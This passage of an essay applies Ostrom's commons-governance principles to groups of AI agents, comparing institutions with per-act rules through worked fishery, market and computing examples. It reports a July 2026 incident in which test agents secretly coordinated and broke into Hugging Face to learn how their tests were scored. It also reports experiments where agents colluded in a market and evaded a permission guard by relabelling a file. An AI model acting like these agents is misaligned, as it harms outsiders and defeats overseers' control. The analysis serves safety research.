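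Ostrom also distinguishes three levels of rules, which are different from these layers of organisations. Operational rules govern daily use, including monitoring and enforcement. Collective-choice rules govern how operational rules are changed, and constitutional rules govern who decides and how. The table below sorts the Valencian decisions by these definitions. Its last two rows come from a meeting in 1435, when 84 irrigators from two canals met in a monastery to approve formal regulations.

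| Decision | Who makes it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a gate when the turn comes | A farmer | Operational |
| Fining a farmer who took water out of turn | The water court | Operational |
| Closing a canal for its yearly cleaning | A committee of the canal's farmers | Collective choice |
| Starting the low-water rules on all seven canals | The syndics, in their second meeting | Collective choice |
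| How to share water in good and bad years | The 84 irrigators of 1435 | Collective choice |
| Which officials to elect, and how | The 84 irrigators of 1435 | Constitutional |

A court's verdict counts as operational because a fine only applies an existing rule to one farmer. The syndics' switch to the low-water rules is a borderline case, because they don't write new rules but change which rules every farmer has to follow.

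Ostrom notes that deeper rules are usually harder to change, which gives people stable expectations. These rules can also determine whose interests count. In Alicante, a farmer needs 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, and 63% of the farms there are smaller than one hectare.

### Groups that cooperate and harm outsiders

The downstream farmers in the example get their 30 units only because both canals belong to a larger organisation. People outside every layer have no such protection, and a group can follow all eight principles while harming them.

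Suppose a group of fishers lands 100 tons a year and sells it at 10 a ton, for an income of 1,000. They agree to land only 60 tons, and the price rises to 20. Their income rises to 1,200, so their customers pay 200 more for 40 fewer tons. The fishers have become a cartel, a group of sellers who restrict supply to raise the price. They may have clear membership, fair quotas, honest monitors, graduated fines and a low-cost court for disputes, and the fish may be thriving. Better monitoring would only help the cartel catch members who undercut the price, and the right to organise would protect it from the authorities.

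Ostrom limited her study to cases where users could substantially harm one another but could not do major harm to outsiders, and she explicitly excluded groups that could control a market price. Her principles therefore explain how a group can last but don't address whether its aims are good. This limit is a serious objection to self-government by AI agents, because they can deal with many people outside their group. A second paper called *Institutional AI* already studies this problem experimentally, testing ways to stop language-model agents from colluding in a market.

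### The July 2026 incident

AI agents have already cooperated on a large scale against an outsider. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The main purpose seems to have been to learn how the tests were scored. A mistake in the tests had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

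The three investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, describe a good deal of self-organisation. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Other agents passed on parts of their work, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to the coordinator. The group developed norms with names such as "HOLD", "VETO", "owner" and "STOP". Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others, a kind of contribution that free-riders avoid.

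None of these arrangements gave Hugging Face a say. Agents joined the intrusion despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. A forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part, but its refusal did not stop the others.

OpenAI had legitimate authority over the agents, and its own summary later described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks." But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know about the intrusion while it was happening. Nobody was enforcing its order that the agents work alone, as with the forest law in Nepal.

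The incident is weaker evidence about commons. Information isn't used up when agents share it, and these agents were all trying to pass similar tests, so they had little reason to compete. Agents that need the same scarce processor time might cooperate much less. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they warn that the AI readers were often unreliable.

Outside authority was also a problem for the investigation, because OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. A critic in the forum discussion wanted an investigator with full access and editorial independence, like the US National Transportation Safety Board.

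### Human authority over a group's aims

Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam addresses this kind of danger in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*. He distinguishes between what a group of agents can accomplish and whether it stays within the goals and limits people have set. An institution may help the group accomplish more while making it less likely to stay within those goals and limits. The table lists his seven principles beside the closest of Ostrom's.

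| Törnberg's principle | What it requires | Closest of Ostrom's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Those who use a shared good help provide it | Benefits in proportion to costs |
| Accountable authority | Officials record their reasons, and others can appeal | Conflict resolution |
| Separate functions | For example, one body judges whether research is sound and another how much attention it deserves | None |
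| Independent views | Judges come from different operators and, if possible, different models | None |
| Criticism and correction | Accepted claims stay open to challenge | None |
| Human direction | People set the aims and acceptable risks, and agents choose their methods | None |
| Learning | People compare different rules and revise them | Collective choice, in part |

The sixth principle addresses the cartel objection. Törnberg uses Ostrom's three levels to separate decisions about authority from daily activity. People keep control of a group's purposes and limits, and agents work within them without asking permission for every step.

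But human direction isn't enough. If three firms instruct their pricing agents to keep prices high, people have set the aim, but the result is still a cartel. Törnberg therefore adds that those in charge must be accountable to the people affected, who in this case include the customers. This condition is the main safeguard against cartels and the hardest to build into software.

In the July incident, the test set the agents' basic aim, a passing score, and much of the harm came from how they pursued it. Letting agents choose their methods is therefore safe only if people also set limits on those methods and notice when agents cross them.

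Törnberg has applied five of the principles in MoltJournal, his journal for research agents, which publishes its rules in machine-readable form and keeps a public log of decisions. He proposes to test such rules on matched groups of agents but has not yet reported results. He accepts that an experiment can measure whether agents keep to an aim, but not whether the aim is legitimate.

### Sanctions with a way back

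In a position paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues approach the problem through sanctions, because a rule has consequences only when somebody enforces it. They ask what else an institution needs for its sanctions to be interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, and how an agent can repair its standing afterwards, rather than calling for more punishment.

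The Valencian court meets most of these conditions. Officials elected by the farmers tell a farmer which of his own canal's rules he broke. The fines in Castellón were usually a few pennies and varied with the offence, and a fine is easy to refund if the court was wrong. Pausing an AI agent is also easy to reverse, but deleting its memory would be much harder to undo.

A court for agents would have to interpret rules too. If a rule allows each agent one job at a time, someone has to decide whether a job that starts ten smaller jobs counts as one. Valencia excludes the syndic involved in a case from judging it, which suggests that an operator should not judge its own agents. The judges should also run on different models from the accused, for the same reason that monitors should.

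*Governance by Design* (2026) goes further and proposes 16 institutions for societies of agents, on the grounds that human societies also need courts, schools and political bodies. It presents the list as a recommendation from sociological theory that no experiment has yet confirmed. Valencia's irrigators managed with far fewer institutions of their own, although they could rely on those of the surrounding city and kingdom.

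Fair sanctions do not answer the cartel objection either, because a cartel can punish its members mildly, reversibly and after a proper hearing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recognise this by aiming for "beneficial forms of cooperation" rather than as much cooperation as possible, but somebody outside the group still has to judge which forms are beneficial.

### Who holds the right to organise

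Ostrom defends the seventh principle partly on the practical ground that users have little reason to work out rules that officials may overturn. Likewise, if ten agents agree on a queue for a shared computer, but any operator can get the owner to override it, the agreement is worth little. The owner could promise to respect the queue and withdraw the promise if the agents misuse it. The agents would then have a delegated power that the owner can revoke, which is less than a right.

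The other reasons for the right apply to people. A bad rule harms the crops of Valencia's farmers, and they pay their own fines. When an agent is penalised, its operator and user bear the consequences. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue on their poster that people should have a say in the values of agents' institutions as long as people bear the consequences, even if AI systems become able to design and run those institutions. Under a law like the Philippine water code, a company that runs a group of agents could hold a share of a resource, but the agents probably could not.

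At the other extreme, people could design all the rules from outside. The general framework in *Institutional AI* uses mechanism design, a branch of economics concerned with finding rules that lead self-interested participants to a good result. The designers would set penalties so that compliance is each agent's best choice, whatever the agent prefers. To do this, they would need to know what agents gain from each offence and how often monitors catch it. Outsiders may lack much of this knowledge, as the example of Alanya's fishing rota suggests.

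Ostrom's three levels allow a compromise. People would keep the constitutional decisions, such as who may join, what the group is for and which outside systems it must leave alone. Agents could propose collective-choice rules, such as the order of a queue, for their operators to approve, and could make operational decisions on their own. Agents may also be able to follow procedures that people set, since those in GovSim-SelfGovern approved fewer removals when a note required a documented violation and a prior warning.

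Giving the right to operators would still leave out everyone else the agents affect. If the operators of the July agents had voted, OpenAI would have been the only voter and Hugging Face would have had no say. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* calls for standard agent IDs, registries of models and automatic containment, which would help outsiders find out who is responsible and stop the harm. Outsiders also need somewhere to take complaints quickly. A weekly court suits farmers but could be too slow for AI agents, since the July agents went from their first messages to the intrusion in about three days.

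## Institutions compared with rules on each act

A group of agents can destroy a shared resource without any of them breaking a rule. In GovSim's lake, the fish left after each harvest double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. Starting from a full lake, 10 tons is the most that five agents can each take without shrinking the stock. If a sixth agent joins and everyone obeys the same 10-ton limit, the stock before each harvest falls from 100 tons to 80 to 40, and the third harvest empties the lake.

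The limit of 10 tons per agent was set by dividing a sustainable catch of 50 tons among five agents, and nobody recalculated it when the sixth arrived. Six agents can now catch 60 tons in total while each stays within the limit, so an inspector who checked every catch would find no violation.

### What a better limit requires

A limit recomputed every month avoids the problem. If the lake holds *h* tons and *n* agents fish in it, a limit of *h*/(2*n*) each leaves half the fish to breed, so the stock does not shrink. Six agents fishing a full lake could then take 8.3 tons each. If nobody noticed the sixth agent until the second month, when the stock had fallen to 80 tons, a limit of 6.7 tons each would keep it at 80, and one month at 5 tons each would refill the lake.

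The agents would find the new limit as easy to follow as the old one, since each still gets a single number. Working out that number is harder, because somebody has to count the members, measure the stock and have the authority to revise the limit. The table shows the stock before each harvest when six agents obey the limit but one of the inputs is wrong.

| Month | Fixed limit of 10 tons | Recomputed, counting only five agents | Recomputed, stock overestimated by 10% | Recomputed correctly |
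|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 40 | 64 | 81 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 51 | 73 | 100 |

With a recomputed limit, the agents take less as the stock falls, so a wrong count or measurement damages the stock gradually, leaving time to find the mistake. With the fixed limit, they keep trying to take 60 tons from a shrinking stock, so the decline speeds up.

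Revisions also have to come soon enough. With six agents, the institution has two harvests to notice the problem, but ten agents taking 10 tons each would empty the lake in the first month. An operator can start copies of an agent in seconds, so an institution for AI agents would have to count its members before each harvest.

Setting the fixed limit low and never revising it takes less work. A limit of 5 tons is safe for up to ten agents. But if only five fish, they catch 25 of the 50 tons they could have had, and if an eleventh joins, the lake is empty after four harvests. Where the resource is plentiful, the unused catch may still be a smaller loss than the effort of running an institution.

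### The case for per-act rules

The fishery is an unfavourable example for per-act rules, which work much better against acts that do harm by themselves, such as deleting a company's database or publishing a password. No level of such acts is safe, so nobody needs to count the agents or divide up a quota. An institution that waited for a pattern of these acts would respond too late.

A per-act rule can also be very clear. An agent told never to send customer files outside the company can apply the rule before it acts, and a program can check each transfer as it happens. If the agent breaks the rule, the log of a single transfer may be enough to show which operator is responsible. Responsibility is much harder to assign when six agents together deplete a lake while each follows the rules.

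Rules on each act don't require agents to trust one another. A block on outside connections works even if every other agent is hostile, whereas an institution can fail if members lie about how much they take or a few of them control the vote. Institutions can also help a group do harm, as in a cartel. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a coordinator and shared norms, but a network block they couldn't bypass would still have stopped them.

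In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) argues for institutions by imagining a city without property rights or traffic laws, where a policeman has to judge every dealing between citizens. In a city with good institutions, most people behave well because behaving badly would leave them worse off. Chai writes about the components inside a single AI system, but the argument applies to groups of agents too. Chai concedes that no institution removes self-interest, and that a good one can at most make misbehaviour disadvantageous, detectable and correctable.

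The analogy is a better argument against correcting behaviour case by case than against rules on individual acts. Traffic law consists largely of such rules, such as stopping at a red light, but the city also needs an institution to decide where the lights go and retime them as traffic grows.

Supporters of institutions also argue that institutions scale better. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, too many to test for harmful interactions. Osmond repeats a claim from *Institutional AI* that a regulator could instead check one set of rules, whatever the number of agents, and then monitor each agent. But the work of monitoring per-act rules also grows in proportion to the number of agents, so institutions have no advantage there. A regulator also cannot always check the rules only once, since in the fishery a sixth agent makes a sound rule unsound.

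### Guarding a single act

Even a simple rule on each act depends on arrangements that support it. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested several such arrangements. It was the first study from POLIS, a research programme on rules for systems of AI agents, and ran 5,280 short episodes, 2,304 of them in its main experiment.

In the main experiment, an agent for one organisation worked on a task involving a restricted file. It needed approval to pass the file to a second organisation, unless the file's terms allowed it to send a sanitised version. A specialist at the second organisation always offered a payoff of 10. The payoff for keeping the work in-house was 10, 8, 5 or 2, and the payoff for asking for approval first was 9. With no rules in force, the agents made no forbidden transfers when the in-house payoff was 10, but made them in 21% of episodes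 when it was 2.

| Rules in force | Episodes with a violation, of 384 | Tasks completed within the rules, of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule, plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 367 |

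There were no violations with either the detailed rule or the guard that checked original permissions. Agents given the detailed rule never attempted a forbidden transfer, while the guard blocked attempts in 51 episodes. A blocked agent could try another route, and in 44 of those episodes it went on to finish the task legitimately.

The guard that checked every action against current permissions failed because an agent could alter the unprotected record it relied on. In some episodes, an ordinary step such as relabelling the file made it look unrestricted, although its owner had never lifted the restriction. All 22 violations happened this way, 18 of them with a single model, DeepSeek V3.2. A per-act rule can therefore need a trustworthy record as much as a fishing limit needs a trustworthy measurement of the stock.

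The guard that checked original permissions was also more reliable when tasks were reworded. In a separate test, 1.7% of episodes under the detailed rule ended in a violation, compared with none under the guard. Giving an agent more information does not always help, since adding the file's original permission to the detailed rule produced seven violations instead of none. According to Abdullah X, even a result of 0 in 384 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 1%, which could mean almost a hundred violations in a system that handles 10,000 such tasks a day.

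These results do not show that written instructions generally work better than software, because the detailed rule stated that relabelling leaves a restriction in place, while agents facing the weaker guard learned which record it checked. The main experiment also provides little evidence about how a population of agents behaves, since only one agent made decisions in each episode.

### A cap on shared computing

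Abdullah X also ran an experiment in which four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw what all four tasks needed and made one request. If the requests totaled more than 100 units, the system scaled them all down in proportion. In some episodes it also capped each request at 30 units and either told the agents the number or hid it.

The cap alone could not keep total requests within capacity, since four requests of 30 come to 120. Suppose the agents need 20, 20, 30 and 30 units, which is exactly 100. If the two smaller users also ask for 30, as the cap allows, the system gives everyone 25. The two smaller users then each get 5 units they can't use, and the other two are each 5 short.

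Some agents asked for more when they could see the cap of 30 units. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to serve their own user, none of 256 requests was for exactly 30 when the cap was hidden, compared with seven when it was visible. Among those told to serve the whole group, the number rose from two to 16. These effects are small, but they show that a published limit can become a target. A short instruction to treat 30 as a ceiling and request only what the task needed brought both numbers to zero.

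Each episode lasted one round, and overuse could not damage the computers, so the experiment is about sharing a fixed supply, not preserving a stock. Its practical lesson is that an institution should explain a limit's purpose when announcing it.

### A market divided between two firms

Some harms come from a pattern of acts that each look like ordinary business. In the market experiment in *Institutional AI*, two language-model agents each ran a firm and decided every round how much to make of two products. Prices fell as total output rose, and each firm could make one product more cheaply than the other. The firms could collude by each specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival.

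A firm may have a good reason to make more of its cheaper product in any one round. The harm comes when both firms keep dividing the products this way and each becomes close to a monopolist.

The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, each agent's instructions included a written "constitution" that prohibited colluding, dividing markets and restricting output to raise prices, but nobody enforced it. In the third, a program looked for signs of collusion in the public market data and imposed penalties from a published schedule.

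One sign was concentration, which economists measure by squaring each firm's market share and adding the squares. An even split between two firms gives 0.5, a 90–10 split gives 0.82, and a monopoly gives 1. The program also checked for specialisation, outputs that moved together, and outputs that stayed unusually similar for several rounds. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended it from the market. A firm could regain good standing by competing again for a few rounds.

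As with fines for Hardin's herder, the average penalty has to cancel the gain. Suppose dividing the market raises a firm's profit from 1,000 to 1,400 a round. A fine of 35% of the 1,400 is 490, so the chance of a fine must be at least 82% (400/490) to remove the gain. A 75% fine is 1,050, so a chance of 38% is enough. The warning costs nothing, so it can deter a firm only through the fines that may follow.

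Each arrangement had 90 runs, spread over three models and three pairings of different models.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition made no reliable difference to collusion, and GPT-5 Mini's firms colluded more with it than without it. The enforced rules reduced collusion for every model and pairing. They worked largely because the program responded to what firms did, issuing at least one warning or fine in 81 of the 90 runs and 427 fines in total.

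The experiment probably overstates the benefit to customers. The collusion score used concentration and specialisation, which could also trigger fines, so the firms had a reason to improve their score regardless of prices. Profits fell partly because of the fines. The agents under the enforced rules also received a notice every round with their status and advice to diversify, while the written prohibition never changed. A version with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

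The written prohibition's failure is surprising because a detailed written rule prevented every violation in the main POLIS experiment. The two studies used different models, but the kind of rule may matter more. An agent about to send a file to another organisation can easily recognise the forbidden act, and in POLIS it lost only one point out of ten by asking for approval. A market agent choosing quantities has no single act to avoid, and it also had instructions to maximise long-run profit. If this explanation is right, written per-act rules should work best where an agent can identify the offence at the time and has a good alternative. Researchers could test this by giving the market agents a concrete per-act rule, such as a minimum output of each product.

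### When the rules cannot cover everything

Enforced rules also have limits. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 proof about trade between a buyer and a seller who each know privately what the item is worth to them. No rules for such a trade can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens without an outside subsidy and without either party losing by taking part. Two agents trading an hour of server time could face this problem even with perfect enforcement.

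Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that rules and incentives for selfish agents will always leave some loss, and that agents also need to be prosocial, meaning they give weight to others' gains and losses. Their argument rests on incomplete contracts, which cannot distinguish between all the situations that call for different actions.

Suppose the fish left in a lake triple in a good month and grow by only half in a bad one. From a full lake, the group can safely take 67 tons in a good month and 33 in a bad one. If the agents can tell which kind of month it is but the enforcer can't, the contract has to set one limit for both. A limit of 33 tons gives up half the safe catch in good months. With a limit of 67, selfish agents take all 67 in bad months too, and the stock falls to 50 tons. Prosocial agents could safely have the higher limit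 because they would take less in bad months without being forced to.

The theorem is less powerful than the title suggests. It assumes that under any available mechanism there are some situations where selfish agents would not settle on the best joint action. It follows almost immediately that selfish agents sometimes do worse than they could. Huang and colleagues accept that the result fails if contracts can cover everything, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider such conditions unrealistic. The theorem leaves open how large the loss is under real rules.

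#### How prosocial an agent has to be

Huang and colleagues describe a prosocial agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the group's total payoff, where λ is zero for a selfish agent. When Hardin's herder adds an animal, he gains 0.85 and the group's total payoff falls by 0.5. He holds back only if 0.5 × λ is greater than 0.85, which requires λ above 1.7.

The researchers estimated λ from the choices that five models made in simple two-player games. The estimate was about 4 for the older GPT-4o and close to zero for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. If these estimates carried over to the pasture, only GPT-4o would choose not to add the extra animal.

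#### Contracts and prosocial instructions

Agents in the main experiments received instructions to be selfish, to maximise the group's payoff, or neither. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, players chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make. A contract could require cooperation but could not depend on effort, much as a firm can check that its partner delivered software but not how hard the partner worked on it. The table gives the group's payoff, averaged over the five models, on a scale where 100% is the best possible result.

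| | Selfish instructions | Neither instruction | Prosocial instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Written contract, not enforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Contract enforced by software | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

The selfish agents mostly kept to the enforced contract but skimped on effort, which the contract did not cover. When the game had no hidden effort, the gap between selfish agents with an enforced contract and the best result shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, too small to distinguish from chance.

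The nearly perfect scores in the right column are less impressive than they look, because an agent that can see all the payoffs and is told to maximise the total only has to find the largest sum. The middle column is probably more relevant to ordinary agents. There, a contract raised the result from 9% to almost 90% without any prosocial instruction, and enforcing the contract made no further difference. These figures support using contracts more strongly than the paper's title does.

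In a version of the GovSim fishery, prosocial instructions helped more than contracts. The group's total catch was about 120 units higher under the most prosocial of six settings than under the least, and the lake lasted four months longer. Unenforced written contracts raised the catch by about 30 units. Enforced contracts lowered it by 28 when the fish grew at a steady rate, because the agents set limits well below the sustainable catch. The agents had the authority to revise these limits, but when a limit was clearly wasteful, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds.

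#### Limits of prosocial agents

Prosocial agents cannot replace enforcement, because even one selfish agent can make the fishery collapse, according to Huang and colleagues. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before cooperating, but an operator may not want to reveal it. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *You Only Align Once* that a single cooperative agent can spread cooperation to others through conversation. But they tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between teams, which has no stock for a defector to destroy while the cooperative agent is still persuading the others.

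Altruistic goals can also worsen coordination. In the POLIS computing experiment, with no cap on requests, GPT-4.1 Mini agents used capacity with 99.7% efficiency when each served its own user, but with only 82.5% efficiency when instructed to maximise everyone's welfare. Some reasoned that this goal justified requesting enough capacity for the whole system's demand, and when several did so, the proportional rule gave too much to the wrong tasks. Abdullah X noticed this only after the planned analysis, so it needs a separate test. But it fits an earlier mathematical result, cited by Huang and colleagues, that altruism makes some congestion problems worse.

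The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that prosocial instructions or training help only when developers and users choose to use them. An institution could make prosocial conduct a condition of membership, but it would then need a way to verify that conduct.

### Matching the rule to the harm

A per-act rule is the right starting point when an act would do harm even if no other agent did anything similar. If the harm depends on how many agents act, or on how their actions combine, somebody has to keep track of what the group does.

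| Kind of harm | Example | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|
| One act is enough | An agent leaks a confidential file | A per-act rule, with a guard that checks records agents can't alter |
| Harmless acts add up | Six agents overfish a lake | An institution that counts members, measures the stock and revises the limit |
| Harmless acts form a harmful pattern | Two firms divide a market | An outside institution that monitors results and penalises the pattern |
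| Nobody can write or check the rule | A partner saves on effort | Agents that give weight to others' interests, alongside whatever rules are possible |

Many shared resources need both per-act rules and an institution, because a single agent can do as much damage as a crowd. Suppose five agents fishing a lake have shares of 10 tons each, and one ignores its share. With no other limit, it can take the 60 tons that the others leave, and no vote or sanction will bring the fish back. If software prevents any agent from taking more than 20 tons at once, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The institution then has time to suspend the offending agent for a month and limit the other four to 7.5 tons each, which would let the lake refill.

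The fixed ceiling gives the institution time to respond, and the institution updates the ceiling as agents join. Bans that protect outsiders, such as one on breaking into other people's computers, belong with the constitutional rules that agents cannot vote away.
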